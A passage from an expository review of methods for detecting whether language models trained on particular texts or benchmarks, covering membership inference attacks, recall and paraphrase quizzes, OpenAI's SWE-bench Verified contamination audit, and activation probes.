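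Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, tested whether many reference models would do better than one. They trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, each on a random half of a pool of web text. For any text, some of the models had therefore trained on it and others had not. Their method, the likelihood ratio attack or LiRA, fits one probability distribution to the losses of each group and compares how well the two distributions account for the target model's loss:

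$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(L(x))}{p_{\text{out}}(L(x))}$$

With 128 reference models and one pass through the training data, the AUC stayed below 0.7 at every model size and was 0.553 for the largest. More reference models barely helped. Many individual predictions also depended so heavily on random details of training, such as the order of the data, that Hayes and colleagues could not distinguish them statistically from coin flips.

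LiRA found some traces of training. Of the 1,000 texts it rated most likely to be members for one model, 713 were members, compared with about 500 expected from guessing. Yet the model could not realistically reproduce any of those 713, since even the easiest would take an attacker about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of getting the next 50 tokens right. As in Orhan's experiment, a trace far too weak for recall can still help with recognition.

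### Repeated exposure

Banaei and colleagues also inserted some arXiv papers several times, and the average effect grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies.

| Copies | Average effect per token | Members caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.023 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.040 | 14% |
| 4 | 0.080 | 41% |
| 8 | 0.159 | 79% |

At 32 copies, the effect reached 0.73 per token, which roughly doubles the probability of a typical token. The detection rates are less precise than the effects because one or two documents determine the threshold when each of the higher copy counts has only about 100 pairs. Still, if 5% of the candidates were members and a detector caught 79% of the members, about 81% of the documents it flagged would be members.

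Hayes and colleagues saw the same trend when they repeated the entire training set. Two passes over half the data gave an AUC of 0.744, compared with 0.620 for one pass over all of it.

Text on the web gets repeated too, sometimes thousands of times. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, used a public index to count exactly how often sentences occurred in the training data of two model families, OLMo 2 and Pythia. The 747 main sentences came from the middles of six well-known novels, including *Moby Dick* and *Dracula*. The two collections of training data often disagree about how common a sentence is, so Nik Khah could vary exposure without changing the sentence. For each sentence s, the study compared

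$$\Delta L(s) = L_{\text{OLMo}}(s) - L_{\text{Pythia}}(s) \quad\text{with}\quad \Delta c(s) = \log(1+c_{\text{OLMo}}) - \log(1+c_{\text{Pythia}})$$

where c is the number of copies in each family's data. If repetition leaves a trace, the family that trained on more copies should predict the sentence better, and the correlation between the two differences should be negative. Within each novel it was, but only just: −0.08 for models with about 7 billion parameters and −0.07 for models with 12 or 13 billion. The second result could easily be due to chance (p = 0.067), and a correlation of −0.08 accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the loss difference.

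Nik Khah compared sentences within a novel because one model family may be better at predicting a particular author. Across the six novels' medians, the correlation for the smaller models was −0.94, but with only six novels, this could reflect such differences between the families as easily as memory.

A second test used only the loss of OLMo 2 1B to distinguish the sentences from non-members, most of which were real sentences with one word replaced by a near-synonym. The AUC was 0.66 for sentences with 1 to 9 copies, 0.59 for those with 10 to 99 and 0.57 for those with 100 to 999, so more copies did not make detection easier. Even these modest scores may overstate the role of memory, because the original word usually fits the sentence better than its replacement, whether or not the model remembers the sentence. In the three OLMo 2 models, at least 92% of the original sentences had a lower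 loss than their altered versions, and in the two smaller models the gap did not grow with the number of copies up to 999.

The results change above roughly a thousand copies. Twelve famous lines, with a median of 1,192 copies, gave an AUC of 0.83 against their altered versions. But sentences with that many copies are famous, and famous lines are common in both collections. All twelve were more common in the OLMo data, and the ratio between the two counts varied much less than it did for ordinary sentences. The same-sentence comparison therefore can't separate the effect of exposure from other features of famous writing. Comparing models of different sizes partly avoids this problem. For the same twelve lines, the average gap in loss between the original and altered versions rose from 0.55 per token in the smallest model to 0.93 in the largest. Nik Khah interprets this growth as a sign of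 memory, but notes that it is based on only twelve lines.

These results seem to conflict with those from the inserted arXiv papers, where eight copies were enough to identify most members, but the two experiments measured traces under very different conditions. Banaei and colleagues scored long papers against a nearly identical model, soon after the papers were inserted. Nik Khah scored sentences of 10 to 16 words whose copies could lie anywhere in pre-training, and compared two model families that differ in nearly everything else. Differences unrelated to exposure could hide a real effect. The correlation of −0.08 shows that this method can recover little of the trace from ordinary sentences, which leaves the size of the trace unknown. The result also doesn't extend to every kind of text, since the largest OLMo 2 models showed strong signs of exposure to GSM8K problems that occurred only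 about six times.

### Forgetting and later training

The effect of one exposure fades as the model trains on other text. Banaei and colleagues tracked this by scoring every document at 24 points during the 50-billion-token stage. The effect fell to 68% of its measured peak after 1,000 to 2,000 further training updates, 39% after 4,000 to 6,000, and 19% after 12,000 to 16,000. True retention is lower, because the first measurement came on average about 500 updates after the exposure, when some of the effect had already faded.

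This forgetting can't be seen in the finished model alone, because early and late documents left traces of about the same size. The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters, fell steadily to zero during the stage. Documents inserted in the first 4,000 updates therefore had a much higher peak (0.084) than those inserted after update 20,000 (0.022), but they kept only 21% of it, compared with 82% for the later ones. Both groups ended at about 0.018. The higher peak and the greater forgetting nearly cancelled out, but this depends on the learning-rate schedule and may not happen in other runs. Banaei and colleagues could not afford to repeat the 4-trillion-token pre-training stage, so the experiment doesn't show how much remains of a document that appeared once, trillions of tokens earlier.

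Post-training removed much less of the trace. After both models went through the official recipe of supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning, 89% of the average effect remained. The AUC fell from 0.767 to 0.697, partly because post-training changed the trace by different amounts in different documents. The trace's size in a given pair before post-training correlated only 0.32 with its size afterwards. Detection became much harder for Stack Exchange posts, whose AUC fell from 0.962 to 0.745, and slightly easier for arXiv papers. So a chat model that wrongly denies having seen a document may still have the trace after post-training.

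For items that first enter the data during reinforcement learning, Tao and colleagues built a detector called Self-Critique. The model first solves the problem, choosing the most probable token at every step. It then receives that solution and an instruction to solve the problem differently. At each token of both solutions, the detector records the entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next token. This gives two sequences of numbers, E₁ and E₂, and the score is

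$$S = \cos(E_1, E_2) \times \frac{\min(|E_1|, |E_2|)}{\max(|E_1|, |E_2|)}$$

where the vertical bars give the length of a sequence, and zeros fill out the shorter one before the comparison. The score is high if the uncertainty rises and falls in the same places in both solutions and the solutions have similar lengths. Tao and colleagues count this as evidence of exposure, because repeated rewards can narrow the model's approach to a problem.

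They tested it by adding half the problems from each of four benchmarks to the reinforcement-learning data of two 7-billion-parameter models. The method's average AUC was 0.70 for one model and 0.64 for the other, compared with 0.59 and 0.54 for the best existing detector. Two of the benchmarks were the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition with only 30 problems a year. The method's AUC for the first model was 0.72 on each edition, but with 15 problems in the training data and 15 left out, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.54 to 0.90. Earlier exposure can also hide the trace. On GSM8K, detection improved for the problems that showed the least sign of having been in the pre-training data. This may be one reason the method did no better than guessing on the released OLMo 2 models, which had already trained on a great deal of mathematics.

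### Why a collection is easier to identify

An effect that is too small to identify one document can still identify a group, because the variation between documents averages out. In the insertion experiment, the average effect was 0.71 standard deviations. A paired test compares each suspect document with a matched document known to be unseen, and asks whether the average difference is above zero. For an 80% chance of detecting a real exposure, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the number of pairs needed is about

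$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.645 + 0.842}{0.71}\right)^2 \approx 12.3$$

or 13 pairs in practice. The two numbers on top come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. When Banaei and colleagues repeatedly drew 13 of their own pairs at random, the test detected the exposure 81% of the time.

A positive result from such a test still needs the same care as a single "seen" verdict. If only 5% of the suspected collections had been in the training data, fewer than half of the positive results would be correct. By the same formula, 32 pairs would be enough for a 95% detection rate with 1% false alarms, raising the share of correct positive results to 83%.

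Testing more documents can't correct for a badly chosen comparison group. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 arXiv papers that were not in the training data with unseen Stack Exchange posts, the test wrongly classified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time, because training on other arXiv papers had made all arXiv papers more predictable. The test also needs more documents when the reference model is weaker. It needs 87 pairs when the reference is the model from the start of the training stage.

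*LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test for collections that doesn't need a nearly identical reference model. For example, an author who suspects a company of training on their books would supply passages from them and comparable unpublished passages, such as drafts. The test computes many membership scores for each passage and uses half of the passages to learn which scores best separate the two sets. It then combines those scores for each passage in the other half and runs a t-test to check whether the two sets' averages differ by more than chance would explain.

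Maini and colleagues tried this on the Pythia models, using the training and held-out portions of the Pile. The test separated the two portions with a p-value below 0.1 for every kind of text, and it gave no false alarms when both sets came from held-out text. A threshold of 0.1 is lenient for accusing a company, since it allows one false alarm in ten when the model never trained on the collection. The test used about 1,000 passages, far more than 13, as expected without a close reference model. If scores follow bell curves, a detector with an AUC of 0.519, like plain loss in the insertion experiment, would need about 2,700 documents in each group to reach the same 80% detection rate, while one with an AUC of 0.566 would need about 220.

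Unpublished text of the same kind is often hard to find, so *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) proposes generating it. Generated text may differ from real text in ways unrelated to training, which would recreate the problem of unmatched groups. The paper also notes that only a positive result is informative. If a test finds no difference, the trace might be too weak to detect with that number of documents.

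*Scaling Up Membership Inference* (2024) extends the method to single documents by splitting each one into paragraphs and testing those as a collection. But paragraphs from one document share its style and subject, so they don't average out variation between documents as separate works would. In the insertion experiment, scoring 4,096 tokens of a paper instead of 16 raised the AUC from 0.587 to 0.726, but scoring the rest of the paper added only 0.003.

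Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, describe a test for whole benchmarks, CoDeC, that needs neither unseen text nor a reference model. It measures the model's loss on each item x_i alone and then again after another item c_i from the same benchmark. The score is the share of the N items whose loss goes up:

$$S_{\text{CoDeC}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[L(x_i \mid c_i) > L(x_i)\big]$$

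An example from an unfamiliar benchmark usually helps the model, because it shows the format and style of the items. If the model already knows the format and style from training, the example adds little and may disrupt what the model has memorized. About 100 items give a stable score, and Zawalski and colleagues treat a score above 80% as a warning sign.

CoDeC separated datasets that were in the training data from unseen ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.999, compared with 0.757 for plain loss. But the unseen datasets were newer than the training data and often different in kind, so this comparison has the same weakness as WikiMIA. Zawalski and colleagues got more convincing evidence by fine-tuning four models on datasets of their choice, after which the CoDeC scores for those datasets always rose above 90%.

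Even so, a high score doesn't mean that the model trained on those items. After fine-tuning on part of MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, a model also scored high on MMLU questions it had not trained on. About 2% of the way through OLMo 7B's training, its scores for the datasets in its training data had already risen sharply, although it had probably not yet trained on most of their items. Zawalski and colleagues acknowledge that closely related or synthetic data can also raise the score. A model trained only on a benchmark's official practice questions could therefore get a high score on its test questions.

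## Testing whether the model can reproduce the item

In a recall test, the tester shows the model part of an item and checks whether it supplies the rest. Unlike a loss-based score, this requires only the model's text. The result can also be easier to judge, since anyone can compare that text with the original. Recall tests differ in how much of the item they include and how hard the rest would be to guess.

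| Test | What the model gets | What counts as a hit |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix continuation | The opening of a text | The exact continuation, or one very close to it |
| Guided instruction | The opening, plus the name of the dataset | The exact continuation, or one very close to it |
| Masked option (TS-Guessing) | A multiple-choice question with one wrong option hidden | The wording of the hidden option |
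| Name cloze | A passage from a novel with a character's name missing | The name |
| Original among paraphrases | The original text and several reworded versions | Choosing the original |
| Canary string | The start of a random string from a benchmark's files | The rest of the string |
| N-gram coverage | The opening, many times over | Long runs of words from the true continuation |

Asking a model to pick the original from a set of paraphrases tests recognition rather than reproduction, because the model sees the whole item. Researchers use it for the same purpose as the reproduction tests.

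### Completing an item or filling a gap

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, define prefix continuation precisely. They split a text into two halves, give the model the first, and let it continue by choosing the most probable token at every step. The model passes if its output equals the second half. For a text of 50 tokens, the right token has to be the model's top choice 25 times in a row. Training can make all 25 tokens more probable, and the model can still fail at the first unusual word. A looser version accepts small differences, measured by the number of edits needed to turn the output into the second half.

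Naming an item's source in the prompt may help the model reproduce the item. *Time Travel in LLMs* (Golchin and Surdeanu, 2023) calls this guided instruction. One of its examples comes from WNLI, a set of sentence pairs about what a pronoun refers to. The first half of the item reads "The dog chased the cat, which ran up a tree ..." The prompt included this text, its label (entailment, meaning that the second half follows from the first), its source (WNLI's validation set), and an instruction to write the second half exactly as it appears there. GPT-4 wrote "The cat waited at the top", an exact match. Without the dataset's name, it wrote a longer sentence that also mentioned the tree and the dog.

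Golchin and Surdeanu argue that only contamination can explain such an improvement, because the two prompts are identical except that one names the dataset. But the name also indicates the format of WNLI items. The second half of a WNLI item repeats part of the first with the pronoun replaced, and given the label "entailment", the obvious candidate is the sentence GPT-4 wrote. A model that knew the format could have written that sentence without having seen the item.

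Another of their examples is harder to explain away. They gave GPT-3.5 a passage about how Jupiter acquired twelve of its moons, before and after fine-tuning it on part of RTE, a similar dataset. GPT-3.5 restated the passage at length before fine-tuning, but afterwards it wrote the short sentence from the dataset, "Jupiter has twelve moons." It also produced at least one exact match after fine-tuning on each of two other datasets.

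To judge a whole dataset, Golchin and Surdeanu test ten items and call the dataset contaminated if GPT-4, acting as judge, finds one exact match or two near-exact ones. The verdicts matched those of human annotators on all 14 sets of items for GPT-4 and on 13 of 14 for GPT-3.5. The annotators judged the same completions and had no access to the training data. The reported accuracy of 92% to 100% therefore measures how well GPT-4 spots matching text, not how well the method identifies exposure.

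A capable model can work out the right answer to a multiple-choice question, but the question's writer made up the wrong options. Testset Slot Guessing (TS-Guessing) therefore hides a wrong option and asks the model for its text. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, tried this on six models with 513 questions from MMLU. Each prompt included the question and the other options, and identified the correct answer. On average, the models reproduced the hidden option exactly 14.2% of the time, and at least half of its words 45.8% of the time. In a second test, they had to supply a word missing from the question, and got it right 47.4% of the time. Reddy M and Karmakar counted 72.5% of the questions as memorized, meaning that the model supplied either at least half of the hidden option's words or the missing word.

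That figure is almost certainly too high. Reddy M and Karmakar compare the results with random guessing, which would find the missing word 0.002% of the time, but a model can often fill in a missing word from context without having seen the question. For example, if three options are 10, 20 and 30, the fourth may well be 40. They didn't test unseen questions, which would have shown how often this happens. A strict web search for the same questions, which probably misses some copies, found only 13.8% of them online with their answers.

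DeepSeek-R1's results also look like a measurement error. It never reproduced an option or a missing word exactly, yet it had the highest rate of partial matches, at 76.6%. The scoring may have included the long reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 writes before it answers, which would contain many of an option's words but never match it exactly. This is a simpler explanation than Reddy M and Karmakar's interpretation that the results show a distinctive form of memory. DeepSeek-R1 also answered only 29% of ordinary MMLU questions correctly in the same study, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the scoring probably misread its answers there too. Without DeepSeek-R1, the average rate of exact matches is 17.0%.

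Before interpreting a hit rate, a tester needs some estimate of how many hits to expect without exposure. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) ran TS-Guessing on existing benchmarks and on newly generated questions about machine learning and finance. All three models guessed the hidden options correctly much less often on the new questions, but they still got some right. In an example from *MMLU-CF* (2024), a model reproduced material from an MMLU item but could only guess at the answer choices of rewritten questions. Neither comparison is perfect, because new questions may also be harder to guess for reasons unrelated to training.

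Name cloze applies the idea to novels. The model is given a passage with one name removed and no other names in it, and has to fill in the missing name. Many names would often fit the context, so a correct answer suggests that the model learned about the book in training. It may not have trained on that passage, though, because a model trained only on summaries of the book can still get "Alice" from a few lines about a white rabbit with a pocket watch.

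A canary string is a long random identifier that benchmark authors put in their files so that developers can find those files in their training data and exclude them. A typical 128-bit identifier has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, too many to guess by luck, so if a model can complete the string from its first few characters, some text containing it must have been in the training data. But people also quote canaries when they discuss benchmarks, so a model may know the string without knowing any of the questions. A filter that searches for the string will also miss any copy of the questions that doesn't include it.

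Researchers also plant canaries on purpose. As *Defending against Reconstruction Attacks with Rényi Differential Privacy* (2022) describes, they insert a canary into the training data and measure how much more the model believes in it than chance would explain. Confusingly, the usual name for this measure is also "exposure". If the inserted string has rank r when the model orders N equally plausible strings by probability, then

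$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 N - \log_2 r$$

With a million candidates, a canary ranked first scores 19.9 and one ranked in the middle scores 1. Unlike a completion test, this score can detect memorization that is too weak for the model to write the string out, but calculating it requires token probabilities.

### Choosing the original among paraphrases

A model that fails to continue a text may still favor the original wording when it sees it. DE-COP, a test by André Duarte and colleagues, presents a passage from a document alongside paraphrases of it and checks whether the model picks the original more often than chance. *Data Contamination Quiz* (Golchin and Surdeanu, 2023) does the same with benchmark items, but changes only individual words. In its example, a summary from the news dataset XSum reports that a hotel chain "has announced it is investing £35m" in new hotels. The altered versions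 use "revealed" or "declared" for "announced", or "spending" for "investing". The model has to pick the version with the dataset's exact wording or a fifth option, "none of these".

Language models tend to favor certain positions in a list, whatever the options are. Golchin and Surdeanu measure this by first giving the model a quiz in which all four versions are reworded. On 100 items from AG News, a dataset of news stories, GPT-4 chose the first position 29 times, "none of these" 71 times, and the other three positions never. They then put the originals in the second position, and GPT-4 chose it 88 times. New rewordings in the same position got no votes. The corrected score is

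$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where p_o is how often the model picks the position with the original in it, and p_e how often it picked that position before. Here p_e is 0, so the score stays at 0.88.

They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 1,000 items from each of two recent datasets, so that they knew what the models had seen. For 100 of the trained items, guided instruction produced a match for at most one, while the quiz identified 70 to 87. On 100 items left out of the fine-tuning, the models picked the original 2 to 5 times. These results suggest that the quiz detects memories too weak for the model to reproduce the item.

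The quiz looks less reliable on a mixture of 50 items seen in training and 50 unseen ones. For GPT-3.5 on one dataset, it estimated that 48% of the items had been seen, close to the true 50%. But the reported precision and recall imply that the model picked the original for 35 of the 50 seen items and 13 of the 50 unseen ones. The estimate is accurate because the 15 misses and 13 false alarms nearly cancel out. Across the two models and two datasets, the false-alarm rate in the mixed quizzes was between 10% and 26%. If only 5% of items had been seen and the quiz identified 70% of them, a 26% false-alarm rate would mean that only about 12% of its "seen" verdicts were right.

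GPT-4 picked the original for 95% of XSum's test items, while guided instruction found matches for 7%. These results are the most striking but also the hardest to check, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many of those items were in the training data. GPT-4 had also written the reworded versions, so it may have preferred the original because a person's wording sounded more natural than its own substitutions. The comparison with new rewordings rules out a preference for the position but not for the human sentence. Giving GPT-4 itself a quiz about news summaries it had not seen would have helped separate this preference from memory.

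### Many attempts, and training the model to succeed

A single continuation can miss text that a model would produce on another attempt. Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, sample many continuations of the same opening and measure how much of the true continuation each one reproduces. For a sampled text o and a true continuation s,

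$$\text{Cov}_L(o,s) = \frac{\text{tokens of } s \text{ in a run of at least } L \text{ tokens shared with } o}{\text{tokens in } s}$$

Suppose the tester gives the model "The old ferry" from the invented sentence about the beekeepers, and one attempt continues "carried nine beekeepers over the bay." With L = 3, the shared runs are "carried nine beekeepers" and "the bay" with its full stop. They cover six of the sentence's seven remaining tokens, a coverage of 0.86. An attempt that continues "drifted slowly across the bay." has a coverage of 0.57, even if the model has no memory of the sentence. The tester can average the attempts or keep the best one. Keeping the best one catches rare successes, but with enough attempts a predictable text will also score well.

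On WikiMIA, coverage had an AUC of 0.64 for one version of GPT-3.5, compared with 0.55 for DE-COP. Because WikiMIA is split by date, Hallinan and colleagues built a harder set from old and new versions of the same Wikipedia articles. They also found newer OpenAI models such as GPT-4o harder to test, and suggested that privacy protections have improved.

In *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction*, Yin, Morris and colleagues (2026) use reinforcement learning to train a copy of the model to continue each candidate text from its opening, rewarding continuations that resemble the real one. They reason that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens what a model can already do, so it should help the model rebuild texts that left a trace in its weights more than texts that didn't. After training, they sample new continuations and use the similarity to the real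 text as the membership score.

Too much reward for the right answer would simply teach the model every candidate, members and non-members alike. Yin and colleagues therefore compare each continuation ŷ with a pool of possible endings: the true one, g₀, and K endings taken from other candidates. The reward is the best match in the pool:

$$r(\hat{y}) = \max_{0 \le j \le K} \text{sim}(\hat{y}, g_j)$$

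A second version, ADRA+, also uses an existing loss-based score to estimate the probability p that the text is a member. Its expected reward is

$$r_{+}(\hat{y}) = p \max_{0 \le j \le K}\text{sim}(\hat{y}, g_j) + (1-p)\max_{1 \le j \le K}\text{sim}(\hat{y}, g_j)$$

Suppose a continuation has a similarity of 0.6 to the true ending and at most 0.3 to any other. Its reward is 0.54 if the estimate p is 0.8, but 0.36 if p is 0.2. ADRA+ therefore rewards the model more for reproducing texts that already looked like members, and some of the final difference comes from the initial estimate p.

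The table gives AUCs for ADRA+, for sampling without training, and, where Yin and colleagues had a reference model, for the difference in loss from that model.

| Texts | Members / non-members | ADRA+ | Sampling only | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | Older / published after 2023 | 0.784 | 0.736 | – |
| arXiv papers | In Olmo 3's data / later papers | 0.924 | 0.815 | – |
| Wikipedia, harder set | Old / new versions of the same article | 0.606 | 0.543 | – |
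| AIME problems | 2021–2024 / 2025 | 0.859 | 0.727 | 0.678 |
| Olympiad problems | Random split | 0.705 | 0.595 | 0.703 |
| WildChat conversations | In the tuning data / left out | 0.656 | 0.569 | 0.662 |

Training improves on plain sampling in every row, so some traces seem to be detectable only after the tester changes the model. But the highest scores come from sets in which the trained-on and unseen items also differ in date. On the olympiad problems, which Yin and colleagues split at random, and on the WildChat conversations, the method does about as well as a simple comparison with a reference model. Its main advantage there is that it needs no reference model. The tester must have access to the model's parameters, or at least permission to train the model with a custom reward, which rules out most commercial models.

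The best result has a different weakness. Yin and colleagues trained a model on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 and tested whether their method could distinguish it from Gemini 2.0 Flash's reasoning about the same questions. They report an AUC of 0.984 for the version without the loss-based estimate. But a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning will tend to write in that style, which alone could make any text by DeepSeek-R1 easier for the model to reproduce than one by Gemini. A fairer test would have compared the training examples with DeepSeek-R1 reasoning that the model had not been trained on.

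Even after the extra training, the models rarely reproduced a text closely. For the books, the average vocabulary overlap between the generated ending and the real one rose from 15.6% to 18.5%. The method detects small differences in how well a model approximates texts.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

The best-known use of recall tests on recent commercial models is OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks, each based on a real bug report or feature request from a public Python project. The model has to change the project's code so that it passes a set of hidden tests. The benchmark also includes the change the project's own programmers made, called the gold patch. Because the projects are public, a model's training data can contain both the problem and its solution even if it doesn't contain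 the benchmark.

OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its staff had judged almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, could be passed only by adding a parameter named "edit_only", which the task description didn't require. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had introduced the parameter around version 4.1. That information may have come from Django's release notes rather than from the benchmark, but it gave GPT-5.2 the same advantage either way.

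OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had the task's ID, description, gold patch and tests, and up to 15 turns to get details from the model it was questioning. It could change the instructions, the question and the opening words of that model's reply. After each turn, a separate model judged how much new information about the task had appeared. For the strongest cases, a further judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much, and OpenAI's staff manually reviewed the published examples.

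Some published examples are stronger evidence than others. Gemini 3 Flash received only a task ID and a request for the exact text and patch. It described the bug, in which Django accepted usernames ending in a line break, and wrote out the whole patch, including the line numbers and both places where the pattern changed. It would be extremely hard to produce that from the ID without having seen the change. The number in the ID is also the number of the original change on GitHub, so Gemini might have learned the patch there.

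Claude Opus 4.5 received an ID and a short description of a change to the astronomy library Astropy. It named the right file and function, and it quoted a comment and the next four lines of code word for word. The gold patch deletes these lines, so they were in Astropy's public code before the fix. The answer is good evidence that Claude had trained on that code. It is weaker evidence that Claude had seen the patch or the benchmark, because the description in the prompt was enough to indicate which lines to quote.

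GPT-5.2 received a task ID and a fragment of the task description saying that a Django function "shouldn't make a database query when username is None". It completed the sentence and wrote a patch that returns early if either the username or the password is missing. OpenAI describes this as the exact gold patch. The two added lines are identical to those in the real patch, but GPT-5.2 put them at the start of the function, while the real patch puts them after the code that looks for the username in a second place. A good programmer could have guessed most of the patch from the fragment, although the fragment doesn't mention the password.

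OpenAI concluded that all three models had seen at least some of the problems and solutions in training. It stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended that other developers do the same, partly because of this contamination and partly because it had found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the 138 difficult tasks it audited. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where the same questioning found fewer and milder cases of contamination and no complete gold patch.

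The conclusion is reasonable, since a few clear cases are enough to show some exposure. The comparison with SWE-bench Pro also suggests that persistent questioning doesn't produce a perfect patch for every task. But OpenAI doesn't say how many of the 500 tasks had strong evidence, so the audit can't show how much contamination raised the scores. The audit also needed an interviewer who had the answer, and an ordinary user asking once might have found no evidence.

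### Completing text that was not in the data

An exact completion does not prove that a model was trained on an exact copy of the text. Liu and colleagues trained language models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages, then looked for 50-token passages whose second half the models could complete exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model completed 151,598 such passages. The researchers then deleted every exact copy of these passages from the training data and trained the model again from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of them.

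For every such passage they looked up in the original data, Liu and colleagues found near-copies that the filter had missed, for example because the wording differed slightly. When they deleted every stretch of text that shared at least five consecutive tokens with a passage, the share fell to about 1%. The remaining passages were mostly patterns that a model can continue without having seen them, such as counting in Roman numerals.

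The 40% figure shows that a correct completion is poor evidence that the model trained on an exact copy of the passage. If near-copies count as exposure, most of the completions in that 40% would be true positives, and only completions of predictable patterns would be false alarms. The figure isn't the false-alarm rate for ordinary unseen text, because Liu and colleagues only retested passages that the first model had already completed. It also doesn't show that models often invent long passages that happen to match real ones.

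A developer could also exploit the gap deliberately, by training on damaged copies of a benchmark and then truthfully reporting that a search for shared word sequences had found nothing. Liu and colleagues took recent texts of about 1,000 characters, including part of a news article about the sprinter Noah Lyles, and made up to 2,000 damaged versions of each. They replaced tokens with random ones in some versions and switched letters between capitals and lower case in others. No damaged version shared a long run of tokens with the original. Even a model with half a billion parameters could complete one of the originals word for word after fine-tuning on versions in which half of the tokens were random. Larger models could generally do this under harder conditions.

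### Exposure that a recall test misses

Recall tests can also fail on items that were in the training data. One reason is that the model memorized them only weakly, as with the 713 texts that Hayes and colleagues identified and the fine-tuned items that guided instruction missed.

Models sometimes refuse to complete an item that they could complete. Golchin and Surdeanu found that the June 2023 version of GPT-4 would finish a partial benchmark item, but the November 2023 version often refused, apparently because of new safeguards against reciting protected text. Both versions could still pick out the original in the quiz, where the answer is a single letter. A drop in completions between versions of a model may therefore mean that the newer version refuses more often but still retains a trace of the item. This could also explain some of the resistance that Hallinan and colleagues found in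 newer models.

Reproduction tests can also miss paraphrased copies, which Fu and colleagues call indirect contamination. A model trained only on a paraphrase is unlikely to produce the original wording, but it may benefit just as much as one trained on the original, as models did from the reworded MuSR stories.

Researchers sometimes use such tests to certify that a model has not trained on a benchmark. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) uses three to choose uncontaminated combinations from 14 models and four benchmarks: TS-Guessing, Min-K%, and a test of whether a model assigns a benchmark's items a higher probability in their published order than in a shuffled one. All three depend on the original wording or order, so a model that had trained on paraphrases in a different order could pass them.

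Shi, Xiang and colleagues tested guided instruction and the Data Contamination Quiz on OLMo-Detect, their benchmark of matched members and non-members. Both methods had an average AUC of 0.49, which is no better than guessing, even though the models did have traces of their training data. On mid-training text, half of which is GSM8K problems, the zlib ratio reached an AUC of 0.85 for the largest model, while guided instruction scored 0.55 and the quiz 0.58.

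Several things could explain the contrast with Golchin and Surdeanu's results. They either fine-tuned their models on the items shortly before testing or used GPT-4, which is probably much larger than any OLMo 2 model. Their datasets were mostly news, reviews and short sentence pairs. *Towards Data Contamination Detection for Modern Large Language Models* (2024) points out that many researchers validate detectors on such traditional benchmarks, while developers evaluate new models on mathematics and code. Guided instruction also depends on naming a dataset, which may help little when the text is an ordinary web page.

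Golchin and Surdeanu designed both tests to judge whole datasets from 10 or 100 items, so a low score on individual texts is partly to be expected. But using more items helps only if members produce hits at a higher rate than non-members, and for a yes-or-no test, an AUC of 0.5 means the two rates are equal.

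## Signs of past exposure in the model's internal activations

Loss-based scores and recall tests measure a model's output. Before producing any output, the model computes long lists of numbers called activations. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, every token has a vector with hundreds or thousands of entries, called the residual stream, which each layer reads and adds to. Anyone with the model's parameters can record these vectors. If exposure to an item changes them in a consistent way, a detector could find traces that don't show in the output, and the model would have information it could use to report truthfully that it had seen the item.

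### Training a probe for membership

To train a linear probe, a researcher runs known members and non-members through the model and records an activation vector h for each text at one layer. The researcher then fits weights w and a constant b so that

$$P(\text{member}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

is close to 1 for members and close to 0 for non-members, and tests the result on texts left out of the fitting. The model itself stays unchanged. A high score means that a simple weighted sum of the activations separates the two groups. It doesn't mean that the model makes any use of that information.

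Probes need stricter controls than loss-based scores because a probe is trained on labels and can use any difference between seen and unseen texts, including topic, style and date. One control is a blind baseline, a classifier trained on the same labels without access to the model. The other is to shuffle the labels and retrain the probe. A probe with thousands of weights can fit a few hundred random labels perfectly, so a high score on the texts it was fitted to is not evidence that it detects past exposure. On new texts, a probe trained on shuffled labels should score about 0.5. A higher score suggests a fault in the procedure, such as choosing the best of many layers by their scores on the test texts.

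In *From Representation to Readout*, Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied both controls. They counted a probe as informative only if it beat a blind baseline built from word frequencies and simple text statistics, and the shuffled version stayed at chance. Their first test used the harder Wikipedia set from Hallinan and colleagues, in which the members are old versions of articles and the non-members are new versions. A probe on the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2-7B reached an AUC of 0.78 at around layer 20, well above the blind baseline. The other two tests used Tulu 3, whose post-training mix is public, and compared texts from that mix with held-out ones. The best AUC was 0.553 on Aya, a multilingual set of instructions, and 0.605 on WildChat, a set of chatbot conversations.

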